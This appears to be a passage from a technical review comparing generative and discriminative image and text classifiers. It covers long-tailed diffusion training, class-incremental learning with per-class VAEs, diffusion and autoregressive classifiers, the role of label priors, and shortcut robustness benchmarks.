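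Rodriguez and colleagues examined the narrowest layer of the denoising network, where the image representation is most compressed. When they trained on CIFAR-10-LT with 5,000 images of the largest class and 50 of the smallest, the representations of tail-class images lay inside the clusters of head classes. When they trained on balanced sets with 100 images per class, the representations scattered and hardly formed clusters, and with 50 per class, the model mostly reproduced its training images. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the overlap comes mainly from relative imbalance and not just from small counts.

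The evidence for this is a set of two-dimensional maps of the representations, which distort distances. Rodriguez and colleagues give no numerical measure of the overlap. A stronger test would keep 50 images of the rare class in every run and vary only the number of images in the other classes.

The proposed remedy, CORAL, adds a loss that pulls together the representations of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes. The table shows its effect on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images are from real ones in the feature space of a pretrained network, so lower is better.

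| Training data | Standard diffusion model | CORAL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 3.84 | 3.30 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, 100 to 1 | 6.17 | 5.32 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, 1,000 to 1 | 13.05 | 11.03 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 3.91 | 2.86 | 27% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 100 to 1 | 7.70 | 5.37 | 30% |

CORAL reduced the distance by almost the same proportion on balanced and long-tailed data. Separating the classes evidently improves generation in general, so CORAL's success is only weak evidence that overlap is what harms the tail classes in particular.

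Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, take a nearly opposite approach. They train the model to make similar predictions with and without the label in the early, very noisy steps of generation, when images of different classes still look alike. Tail classes can then draw on what the model has learned from head classes. A second loss pushes the representations of different images apart, whatever their class, to increase variety. On ImageNet-LT, the FID of tail classes fell from 33.9 to 22.5, and that of all classes from 19.9 to 15.1.

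A smaller experiment uses for training a long-tailed version of TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with small images. It also includes a model trained on balanced data as a reference.

| Training | FID of tail classes |
|---|---|
| Long-tailed data, standard model | 40.1 |
| With resampled batches | 33.6 |
| With the two new losses | 37.9 |
| With both | 30.4 |
| Balanced data, standard model | 25.6 |

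The complete method recovered about two thirds of the difference between long-tailed and balanced training. Resampling alone helped more than the new losses alone, and combining them helped most. The images of head classes did not get worse.

### How head classes affect p(x|y) for tail classes

In both studies, one network generates all the classes and takes the label as an extra input. Of the 12,406 images in CIFAR-10-LT, only 50 show the rarest class, trucks, so truck images contribute about 0.4% of the training loss. Training therefore adjusts the shared parameters almost entirely to fit other classes. The few parameters specific to trucks then have to adapt the shared model to trucks using only those 50 images. If a separate network learned each class, the number of airplane images could not affect p(x|truck).

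A small model shows how this can harm a classifier even with the right prior. Take the two Gaussian classes with means −1 and +1, and describe each mean as a shared value m plus an offset d_y for the class. To keep the offsets from fitting chance variation, training minimises

Σ n_y (x̄_y − m − d_y)² + 20 Σ d_y², with both sums over the classes,

where x̄_y is the average of the training examples of class y. For simplicity, assume that these averages equal the true means.

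With five examples of each class, the fitted means are −0.2 and +0.2. They are much too close together, but the boundary between them is still at zero, so a classifier with equal priors reaches the best possible accuracy, 84.1%. Adding 1,275 examples of the left class moves the shared value to −0.66 and the fitted means to −0.99 and −0.33. The fitted right mean has moved most of the way to the left class, although the right class's examples have not changed. With equal priors, the boundary is now at −0.66 and balanced accuracy falls to 79.2%.

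In this model, relative imbalance causes errors that small counts alone do not, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose for diffusion models. The classifier recognises 95% of examples from the right-hand class but only 63% from the left-hand class, so it over-predicts the rare class. An implicit prior would instead make it under-predict that class. Deep networks share parameters in more complicated ways and could err in either direction. This may have happened in GenNLI, which used one network to compute the probabilities for all its labels. In each case, the training frequencies can still affect the predictions through p(x|y) even when the explicit prior is correct.

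### From generated images to labels

Rodriguez et al. and Chen et al. evaluate the images their models generate, not the labels the models would assign to test images. Other work uses generators to help discriminative classifiers. Rodriguez et al. describe two such methods from 2024. LDMLR generates extra features for training, and DiffuLT generates extra tail-class images and filters out unsuitable ones. In both, a discriminative classifier makes the final decision, so their accuracy does not measure how well a diffusion model classifies.

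Poor generation is only indirect evidence of poor classification. To classify an image correctly, a classifier needs p(x|y) to be higher for the correct class than for the others. A model that draws trucks badly may still satisfy this for most photographs of trucks. A model that has memorised 50 trucks can generate convincing ones but give a low probability to a new truck.

The remedies could also affect the two tasks differently. A diffusion model can classify an image by comparing how well it predicts the added noise under each label. Chen and colleagues train the model to make the same predictions with and without the label at the noisiest steps, which removes information that this comparison could use. CORAL puts most weight on the less noisy steps and separates the classes there, which might also help classification.

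A direct test would run such models as classifiers on the balanced test images of CIFAR-100-LT or ImageNet-LT, with a uniform prior, and report accuracy separately for many-, medium- and few-shot classes. They should be compared with a discriminative network that uses logit adjustment and is trained on the same images, since even a nearest-class-mean classifier beats an uncorrected softmax network by 20 points on few-shot classes.

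## Learning image classes one group at a time

In class-incremental learning, classes arrive in groups, called tasks, and the images of earlier groups are no longer available when a new group arrives. A network might learn the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and then have to choose among all ten. During the last task, 8 and 9 each make up about half of the training data and the other eight digits are absent, but in the test data every digit makes up about a tenth. The way each digit is written doesn't change, so this is a label-prior shift. For the old classes it is the most extreme one possible because they have no training images left, whereas even the rarest class on a long-tailed benchmark has a few.

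### Why only the latest classes remain

When a softmax network trains on an image, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class c is q(c|x) − 1 if the image belongs to class c, and q(c|x) otherwise. *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (Shen, Jie and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why networks favour new classes. No image in the current task belongs to an old class, so the derivative for each old class is always positive and every training step pushes its score down.

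Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, trained a softmax network on handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each, and its final accuracy was 19.9%. A network that recognised every 8 and 9 but no other digit would score about 20%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, found that a network trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes.

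Prior correction cannot undo this, because for an old class it would multiply an output of zero by a prior ratio of 0.1/0. A real network gives old classes a tiny positive probability, but its size depends on how long the network has trained, so rescaling it would not recover p(x|y).

The network also overwrites its features. Researchers measure this with a linear probe, a new output layer trained on the frozen features using labelled images of the old classes. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100 without stored images, probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level before the network had learned that task. Networks with pretrained features lose much less. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that probe accuracy hardly dropped in these networks, and *Balancing the Causal Effects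 in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) also reports that pretrained features resist forgetting.

Probes can overstate what a network has retained, because they are trained on old images that are no longer available to the network. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning that a successful probe does not prove that knowledge of the old task survives.

### Classes that never meet

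Even a network that forgot nothing and had no bias towards recent classes would have had no chance to learn how a 3 differs from an 8, because the two digits never appeared in the same task. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, call this task confusion. They show that training a classifier on N classes amounts to training one binary classifier for each pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and five tasks of two digits each cover only 5 of them.

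An example shows why the prior cannot supply the other 40. Suppose a first task contains two Gaussian classes with means −1 and +1, and a second task contains two with means 5 and 7, all with standard deviation 1. We train one logistic regression on each task and keep both, so training on the second task overwrites nothing. At x = 6, the second regression gives each of its classes 50%, while the first gives the class with mean +1 a probability of 99.999%. The more confident regression is wrong, because the density at x = 6 is about 160,000 times as high under either class of the second task as under the class with mean +1.

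Each regression has learned only the ratio between its own two densities, and putting all four scores into one softmax does not fix this. If the weights start at zero, the two classes in each task end up with slopes of −1 and +1. Prior correction adds a constant to each score, so of two classes with the same slope, one always scores higher. The classifier can therefore predict at most two of the four classes, which limits its accuracy to 50% when all four are equally common. Bayes' rule with the four densities and a uniform prior reaches 83.0% accuracy.

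Khademi Nori and Kim propose that a discriminative network that only avoids forgetting can score at most 100%/T after T tasks, although they acknowledge that some published results exceed this limit. In their experiments, plain training and penalties on changing important parameters both stay below it. However, these accuracies are weak evidence for task confusion. A network that tells the classes within each task apart but guesses the task at random would average 100%/T, but so would one that always chooses the latest task. The predictions that Huang and colleagues counted fit the second pattern. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of never seeing classes together by using an ensemble that retains everything it has learned.

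### One density model per class

Van de Ven and colleagues avoided all three problems by training a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) for each class, on images of that class only. A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. To find the density of a test image x under class y, one would have to average p(x|z) over all possible codes, which is impossible to do exactly. Importance sampling approximates the average as follows:

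1. The encoder for class y takes x and outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over codes that could have produced it.
2. The classifier draws S codes from this distribution.
3. For each code, the decoder predicts an image. The density p(x|z) is a Gaussian around that prediction, so it is higher when the prediction is closer to x.
4. The classifier multiplies p(x|z) by p(z), the density of the code under a standard Gaussian, and divides by q(z|x).
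5. It averages the S results.

In symbols,

p(x|y) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(x|z_s) p(z_s) / q(z_s|x), where the sum runs over the S codes.

Step 4 is needed because the encoder produces codes that suit the image, so a plain average of p(x|z) over those codes would usually be too high. The distribution p(z) describes codes within one class and is unrelated to the class frequencies p(y).

For example, let the code be a single number from a standard Gaussian, and let x be the code plus standard Gaussian noise. The exact density at x = 2 is 0.104, and a perfect encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. If the code is 1, the calculation is 0.242 × 0.242/0.564 = 0.104. If the code is 0, it is 0.054 × 0.399/0.208, which is also 0.104. One code is therefore enough with a perfect encoder, but real encoders are approximate, so the results vary between codes and averaging the results over more codes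 helps.

Van de Ven and colleagues used 10,000 codes per class, so classifying one MNIST digit took 100,000 decoder predictions and classifying one CIFAR-100 image took a million. With only one code per class, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 91.1% on MNIST and from 56.0% to 50.9% on CIFAR-10. The classifier chose the class with the highest density, so its prior was uniform, which matched the roughly equal class sizes.

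### Four datasets without stored images

The experiments used four datasets, and no method could store images from earlier tasks. CORe50 consists of frames from short videos of moving objects, and the surroundings differ between the training and test images.

| Dataset | Classes | Tasks | Training in each task | Pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5 | 2,000 steps of 128 images | none |
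| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 steps of 256 images | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 steps of 256 images | convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 |
| CORe50 | 10 | 5 | each image once, one at a time | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet |

On the last two datasets, the VAEs modelled the output of the pretrained layers instead of the pixels.

Four of the competing methods correct the bias of the output layer. Three (CWR, CWR+ and AR1) keep the output weights of all classes at a similar magnitude. The fourth, the labels trick, leaves the classes of other tasks out of the softmax during training, so training on a new task does not lower their scores. Generative replay trains a generator alongside the classifier and mixes generated images of old classes into the new data. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) keeps a running mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.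 Like the VAEs, it is a generative classifier, but it cannot learn features.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. For methods with several variants, it shows the best variant for each dataset.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, task by task | 19.9 | 18.7 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Bias correction | 48.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 45.3 |
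| Generative replay | 91.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| SLDA | 87.3 | 38.4 | 44.5 | 70.8 |
| One VAE per class | 93.8 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 70.8 |
| Softmax network, all classes at once | 98.2 | 82.1 | 54.1 | 71.9 |

The VAEs came first on three datasets and tied with SLDA on CORe50. When Khademi Nori and Kim reran the benchmarks in 2024, the VAE accuracies changed by less than 0.1 points.

### What the VAE results show about the prior

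Each VAE trains only on its own class, so the order of the classes makes no difference. The VAEs would also have reached 56.0% on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes available from the start, while a softmax network reaches 82.1% under that condition. The generative classifier won the incremental test because learning the classes in sequence did not reduce its accuracy.

Three differences between the VAEs and the softmax network could explain this, and all three matter. The VAEs had a uniform prior that matched the test data, separate parameters that later classes could not overwrite, and densities that can be compared between classes from different tasks. If the user had taken p(y) from the last task, the VAE classifier would also have predicted only the latest two digits. If one VAE had learned all the classes in turn, with the label as an extra input, later classes could have overwritten its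 model of earlier ones, even with a good prior. Van de Ven and colleagues expect practical systems to share parameters between classes, and they acknowledge this risk.

A drawback of separate models, as *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) points out, is that their number grows with the number of classes, although each model needs only its own class's data. To make the comparison fair, Van de Ven and colleagues gave the VAEs about as many parameters in total as generative replay used.

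In another experiment, they removed both the wrong prior and the overwriting by drawing images from the finished VAEs and training a softmax network on all classes together. It reached 85.9% on MNIST, 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 33.8% on CIFAR-100 and 47.9% on CORe50, between 8 and 42 points below the VAEs, probably because the generated images differed from real ones. The CIFAR-10 samples looked poor, and a softmax network can learn to rely on details that only generated images have. Class frequencies therefore don't explain the VAEs' lead over this network.

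### How much the output layer explains

The bias-correcting methods roughly show how much accuracy the output layer alone accounts for. The best of them recovered 37% of the gap between learning task by task and learning all classes at once on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10, 34% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on CORe50. The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets without pretrained layers, differ widely, perhaps because useful features are much harder to learn for photographs than for digits.

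The methods also change how the features develop, so these percentages are not a clean measurement. CWR and CWR+ freeze the hidden layers after the first task, and AR1 restricts how much they can change. Making the output weights similar in magnitude also differs from dividing by the training prior. The CORe50 comparison limits the role of the features, since every method used the same fixed ResNet-18. SLDA, a linear classifier, scored 70.8% on those features, while the best bias-corrected network scored 45.3%. The features contained most of the information needed, but correcting the bias was not enough to use it.

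Shen and colleagues changed only the last step of classification. They trained networks with ordinary cross-entropy in one pass through the images, but stored up to 1,000 old images and replayed some alongside the new ones, so old classes never disappeared completely from training. They then compared the softmax output with the nearest-class-mean rule, using the stored images to calculate the means. This rule assumes equal class frequencies and ignores the biased output weights. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 44.5%, about a fifth of the way to the 62.4% reached by a network trained once on the same images in random order. On CIFAR-100, split into twenty tasks, accuracy stayed at 9.0%, compared with 20.6% for random order.

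The training prior was more skewed on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Each training step used ten new and ten stored images, so near the end of training, a new class was about 21 times as common as an old one, compared with six times on CIFAR-10. The greater skew could have led to a larger gain, but the memory held only about ten images of each class, and a mean of ten images may be too inaccurate for the rule to benefit from a better prior. Kang and colleagues' results on long-tailed data also suggest that this rule recovers less accuracy than a rebalanced softmax layer, so the experiment may understate the effect of the bias.

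Changing the training loss helped more. The nearest-class-mean rule reached 51.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Adding a discriminative loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 13.7%. Much of the success of Shen and colleagues' full method therefore comes from better features.

Stored images also make prior correction possible, because every class then has a training frequency above zero. Huang and colleagues added the logarithm of each class's current frequency to its score during training, as balanced softmax does. Ordinary replay assigned about 38% of CIFAR-100 test images to the latest ten classes, although only 10% belonged to them. The adjustment brought the shares close to the correct ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 2,000 stored images for the first three datasets and 20,000 for ImageNet.

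| Dataset | Tasks | Replay | Replay with adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 50.3 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 14.3 | 18.7 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 31.8 | 39.3 |

Not all of this gain comes from correcting the prior. Huang and colleagues counted class frequencies separately for each batch of 64 images. Under their formula, a class absent from a batch drops out of the softmax, so that batch does not lower the class's score, much as in the labels trick. When they instead calculated frequencies over the data stream and the replayed images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 22.1%, compared with 19.4% without adjustment in the same tests.

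Lanzillotta and colleagues found that storing few images also harms the output layer. A small memory was enough to keep old classes separable in the features, but the output layer needed a far larger one to classify them well. When few images are stored, many boundaries fit all of them, and most are wrong for the class as a whole. This can happen even when the training prior is uniform because every batch contains all classes equally often. Tail classes in long-tailed datasets have the same problem.

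### Ten classes from ImageNet

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) ran a newer test with stronger image models in place of the VAEs. They divided the first ten ImageNet classes into two tasks of five. For each task, rather than each class, they trained two separate models from scratch: a visual autoregressive model, which predicts an image step by step from coarse to fine, and a diffusion model. The discriminative baseline was a ResNet-50 that learned the tasks one after the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

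| Classifier | First task | Second task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 82.4 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 with CWR | 83.2 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Diffusion model | 78.4 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| Autoregressive model | 72.4 | 82.4 | 77.4 |

The ordinary network lost all its accuracy on the first task, but CWR brought accuracy to within five points of the autoregressive model's. With only two tasks, features from the first five classes were good enough to recognise many images of the other five. There is no result for a network trained on all ten classes at once, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered.

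Chen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The accuracies on each task are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits ImageNet's usual 50 validation images per class, or 250 per task and 500 in total. If so, the autoregressive model classified 25 more images correctly than CWR (5 points) and seven more than the diffusion model (1.4 points). If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.7 points, so the first lead is uncertain and the second could easily be due to chance.

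Training density models separately can also have an effect similar to a wrong prior. If the model for the second task gives all images slightly higher densities than the model for the first, the classifier will choose the second task too often, even with a uniform p(y). The autoregressive model did ten points better on the second task, but the classes in that task may have been easier for it. With more tasks, there would be more separately trained models to compare, but no larger test of a density-based image classifier in this setting appears to have followed.

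## Diffusion and autoregressive image classifiers

Newer image generators model p(x|y) much better than the VAEs of 2021, and the best now classify ImageNet images almost as well as strong discriminative networks. Users should be able to adapt these classifiers to new label frequencies by changing the explicit prior, but researchers nearly always leave it uniform and mostly test the classifiers on changes in image appearance.

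### Classifying by removing noise

Developers train a diffusion model on images with added noise. The model receives a noisy image, the noise level and a label, and predicts the noise. To classify a new image x, it repeats this task under every possible label:

1. Draw random Gaussian noise ε and a noise level t, and mix the noise into the image: x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) ε. The number a_t is close to one at low noise levels and close to zero at high ones.
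2. For each label y, let the model predict the noise from x_t, t and y.
3. Calculate the squared difference between each prediction and ε.
4. Repeat this with other noise and other noise levels, using the same draws for every label, and average the errors for each label.
5. With a uniform prior, choose the label with the lowest average error. Otherwise, convert the errors into log-likelihoods, add log p(y) and choose the label with the highest total.

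The method works because the model has learned what each class looks like. If the image shows a truck, the label "truck" helps the model to separate the truck from the noise, and a wrong label helps less or misleads it. In symbols,

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − Σ λ_t ‖ε̂(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, λ_t is a weight for each noise level and the sum runs over the draws. With suitable weights, the right-hand side estimates a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

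The error varies widely between draws, so a classifier typically needs 100 to 250 predictions for each label. With 1,000 labels, classifying one image could require up to 250,000 runs of a large network. Users therefore often try every label with a few draws and use the remaining draws on the most promising labels.

### Classifying by predicting image tokens

An autoregressive model first converts the image into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of small visual patterns. It then predicts each token from the earlier ones and the label. Adding up the log-probabilities gives

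log p(x|y) = Σ log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}, y), where the sum runs over the tokens.

The image is already known, so the model can calculate all the terms in one run per label. The visual autoregressive (VAR) model that Chen and colleagues used predicts whole grids of tokens, from coarse to fine. The grids contain 680 tokens in total, but the five coarsest contain only 55. Their classifier, A-VARC+, uses the six coarsest grids to narrow the candidates to ten labels, then all the grids to narrow them to three. It chooses among these three by averaging the likelihoods of slightly altered versions of the image. They also fine-tuned the model to give images a higher probability under the right label and a lower one under wrong labels, so A-VARC+ is not trained purely as a generative model.

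The table shows accuracy and computation per image on 100 ImageNet classes. The unit of computation is a billion arithmetic operations.

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | discriminative | 91.9 | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | discriminative | 94.2 | 16.9 |
| IBINN, a normalizing flow | generative | 51.1 | 9.2 |
| Diffusion model | generative | 90.3 | 415,056 |
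| VAR, without additions | generative | 83.3 | 14,105 |
| A-VARC+ | generative | 89.3 | 4,649 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion model but is one percentage point less accurate. It still needs more than 1,100 times as much computation as ResNet-50, which is more accurate. If the prior were not uniform, a user would have to add log p(y) before shortlisting labels, because the first stage could otherwise discard a common class that would have won with the prior included.

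Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, used a model that can predict an image's tokens in any order. They averaged the log-likelihoods over 20 random orders, which raised accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 71.2% to 81.3%. A diffusion model of similar size reached 77.2%, and DINOv2, a strong discriminative method that learns its features without labels, reached 82.7%. Their model classified images up to 25 times as fast as the diffusion model.

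All these classifiers assumed equal class frequencies, as in ImageNet's validation data. The results show that estimates of p(x|y) have become accurate enough for competitive classification, but the experiments didn't test whether an explicit prior helps.

### Five benchmarks with misleading features

The best-known evidence that such classifiers withstand a change in the data comes from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, in which Li, Kumar and Pathak compared the two families on five benchmarks:

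- **Waterbirds:** the label is the type of bird, and the background usually matches it.
- **CelebA:** the label is blond or not blond, and very few of the blond people in the training data are men.
- **Camelyon17:** the images show tissue that may contain cancer. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth.
- **FMoW:** the labels describe the use of land and buildings in satellite images, and the test images come from a later period.
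- **CivilComments:** the label is whether an online comment is toxic, which is associated in the training data with mentions of groups such as Muslims or Black people.

The generative classifiers were diffusion models for the images and an autoregressive language model for the comments. The discriminative baselines were ResNets of three sizes for the images and a transformer for the text. All the classifiers were trained from scratch, except that the diffusion models used a pretrained encoder to compress the images. One baseline sampled every class equally often during training, and two others put more emphasis on examples that were difficult for a first network.

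In the table, the number before each arrow is accuracy on data like the training data. The number after it is accuracy on the fourth hospital's images for Camelyon17 and on the worst-performing group for the other datasets.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Class-balanced training | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 90.8 → 31.6 | 96.8 → 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 → 50.5 | 94.1 → 68.9 | 91.2 → 69.4 |
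| Camelyon17 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 → 27.5 | 39.3 → 26.1 | 62.8 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 → 53.3 | 90.1 → 58.1 | 79.8 → 61.4 |

The generative classifiers had the highest shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, even against the two baselines that the table omits. On data like the training data, they were the most accurate on Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW.

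Network size does not seem to explain this. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did little better. The pretrained encoder mattered on Waterbirds. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above that of the discriminative networks. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy on the fourth hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

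### Where label frequencies enter

On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, each group combines one label with one other feature, such as blond men. All members of a group have the same label, so the group's label frequencies differ sharply from those of the training data. Correcting the prior to match a single group would not make sense, because it would reveal the label. The prior still affects the result, though, because a classifier that under-predicts blond hair will do badly on blond men. The class-balanced baseline roughly indicates how much the prior matters, although sampling classes equally also changes what a network learns.

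On CelebA, class-balanced training raised the discriminative network's worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points, nearly closing its 18.9-point gap to the diffusion model. The diffusion model predicted the label with the lowest error, which implies a uniform prior, whereas the discriminative network had learned from the training data that blond people were rare. The difference in priors may therefore account for nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage on this dataset. Sudakov and colleagues found a smaller effect with discriminative transformers, where balancing closed 32% and 40% of the gap to a diffusion model at the two model sizes they tested.

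On Waterbirds, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points, so the prior cannot explain the generative classifier's 47-point lead. The lead must come from how the classifiers use the background, which is part of p(x|y).

Balancing made no difference on Camelyon17, as expected if healthy and cancerous tissue were already equally common in training. The advantage probably depends on how the classifiers handle the fourth hospital's images, which look different, and may also depend on the particular networks. Li, Kumar and Pathak described their results on this dataset as noisy, and a diffusion model did worse on the fourth hospital than one about a fifth of its size. In Sudakov and colleagues' tests on that hospital, diffusion models reached 58.6% and 52.5%, ordinary discriminative networks reached 58.1% and 53.8%, and their autoregressive classifier reached 78.3% and 76.3%.

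FMoW is the most likely of the five to contain an ordinary label-prior shift, since land use differs between regions and changes over time. The images also change, and the benchmark's results do not separate the effects of the two changes. Class-balanced training lowered accuracy, but equal class frequencies may be no closer to the worst region's frequencies than the training frequencies were. The generative classifier also led by 11.7 points on data like the training data, so at least part of its advantage does not come from the shift.

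About 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, so always answering "not toxic" would be about 89% accurate. The generative classifier reached only 79.8%. Its uniform prior makes the odds of "toxic" about eight times what the training frequencies would give, so the classifier should catch more toxic comments but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. On the worst group, class-balanced training closed 4.8 points of the 8.1-point gap between the ordinary network and the generative classifier. As with CelebA, a different effective prior could explain much of the gap.

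### When the generative model ignores the shortcut

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied artificial data with two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. One "core" feature has mean y and standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature of size B has the same sign as y in 90% of examples and the opposite sign in the rest, which make up the minority. About a thousand other features contain only noise.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone is enough to classify almost every example correctly. Linear discriminant analysis hardly used the shortcut after only 16 training examples, but logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. With so many noise features, logistic regression can fit a small training set perfectly in many ways. Training favors the fit with the widest margin between the classes, and using the shortcut helps widen that margin.

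With unlimited data, discriminant analysis gives the core feature a weight of 2/0.15², or 89. It gives the shortcut a weight of 1.6B/(0.36B²), or 4.4/B, so the shortcut moves the score by only 4.4 in either direction, whatever its size.

The advantage disappears when the core feature is less reliable. With σ = 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the shortcut's contribution of 4.4 becomes important. Discriminant analysis classifies only 63% of the minority correctly, even with unlimited data. Logistic regression classifies 84% correctly because it can learn the shortcut's correct contribution, which is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Discriminant analysis doubles this contribution because it models a feature with two possible values as Gaussian. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's simulations, discriminant analysis also did worse than logistic regression at σ = 0.6, both on the minority and overall.

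They then varied the shortcut's size and the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the generative classifier usually did better on both kinds of test data, and with little noise the discriminative one did. With moderate noise, the discriminative classifier had higher overall accuracy, but the generative one did better on the minority. The classes were equally frequent throughout, so these results concern shortcuts and overfitting, and none of the differences comes from the prior.

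### The opposite result for text

In a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues argue that generative classifiers do not avoid shortcuts in general. They repeated the artificial test with two small neural networks in place of the linear methods. The generative network was consistently less accurate than the discriminative one, both overall and on the worst group, and its accuracy fell almost to chance as they added noise features. A pair of small transformers gave similar results.

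The networks in the experiment were matched in size and training, but the generative ones model each feature, given the earlier features and the label, with a single Gaussian. Within each class, the shortcut has two peaks, one for the majority and one for the minority. A single Gaussian cannot represent both, so the generative networks share the defect that makes discriminant analysis overweight the shortcut. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of generative training from the effect of a poorly chosen density, though this defect alone would not explain why noise features did so much harm.

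Their language experiments do not have this problem, because language models can represent any distribution over the next word. In one experiment, they used a language model to rewrite film reviews, usually putting positive ones in young people's slang and negative ones in the style of Shakespeare. At test time, they assigned the styles at random. After training with 90% of the reviews in the matching style, the generative classifier (GPT-2) and the discriminative one (BERT) were both about 90% accurate overall. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT's accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was almost zero. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

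They also used CivilComments. The table shows overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. In the last column, GPT-2 reads the comment and then predicts the label. Kasa and colleagues call this version pseudo-generative, but it outputs p(y|x), so it counts as discriminative here.

| Model size | BERT | GPT-2, generative | GPT-2, label last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 91.6 → 38.1 | 88.6 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 3.8 |
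| Medium | 91.7 → 43.3 | 89.7 → 27.1 | 91.6 → 52.9 |
| Large | 91.9 → 42.2 | 90.0 → 36.7 | 92.1 → 54.0 |
| Pretrained | 93.0 → 44.8 | 88.3 → 32.8 | 92.5 → 40.6 |

This contradicts the earlier result on the same dataset, where the generative classifier had the best worst-group accuracy. Different effective priors could partly explain the conflict. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative classifier had lower overall accuracy (79.8%) and higher worst-group accuracy (61.4%), as expected if it labels comments toxic more readily. They chose among training runs by balanced accuracy, whereas Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which favours classifiers that do well on harmless comments.

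The smallest generative model has exactly the same scores as a program that always answers "not toxic", which is surprising for a classifier with a uniform prior. Kasa and colleagues' formula for the model's score adds the log-probabilities of all tokens, including the initial label token. If their program does this too, the score includes the training prior, which favours "not toxic" by log(88.6/11.4), or 2.05. If it does not, the network must have learned to give nearly every comment a higher probability under the common label, as may have happened with GenNLI. A comparison that used the same stated prior for both families and varied the trade-off between errors on toxic and harmless comments would help to settle the disagreement.

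### How much a prior can change an image's score

Changing the prior from equal frequencies to 100 to 1 raises the common class's log score by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to the rare class's. An image's log-likelihood is a sum over hundreds of tokens or thousands of pixel values. The images in Sudakov and colleagues' main tests have 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384, so a model that gave every token equal probability would assign an image a log-likelihood of about −2,484. If one label makes each token 1.8% more probable than another label does, the image's log-likelihoods under the two labels also differ by about 4.6.

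A large difference in log-likelihood between classes is appropriate when an image clearly fits only one of them, since the prior should then hardly matter. A large difference is a problem when the model exaggerates it. Suppose the correct difference between two similar dog breeds is 2, so that the image is about seven times as probable under the first breed. A prior of 100 to 1 in favour of the second should then reverse the decision. If the model gives a difference of 40 instead, the same prior has almost no effect, and the model assigns nearly all the probability to a label that is probably wrong.

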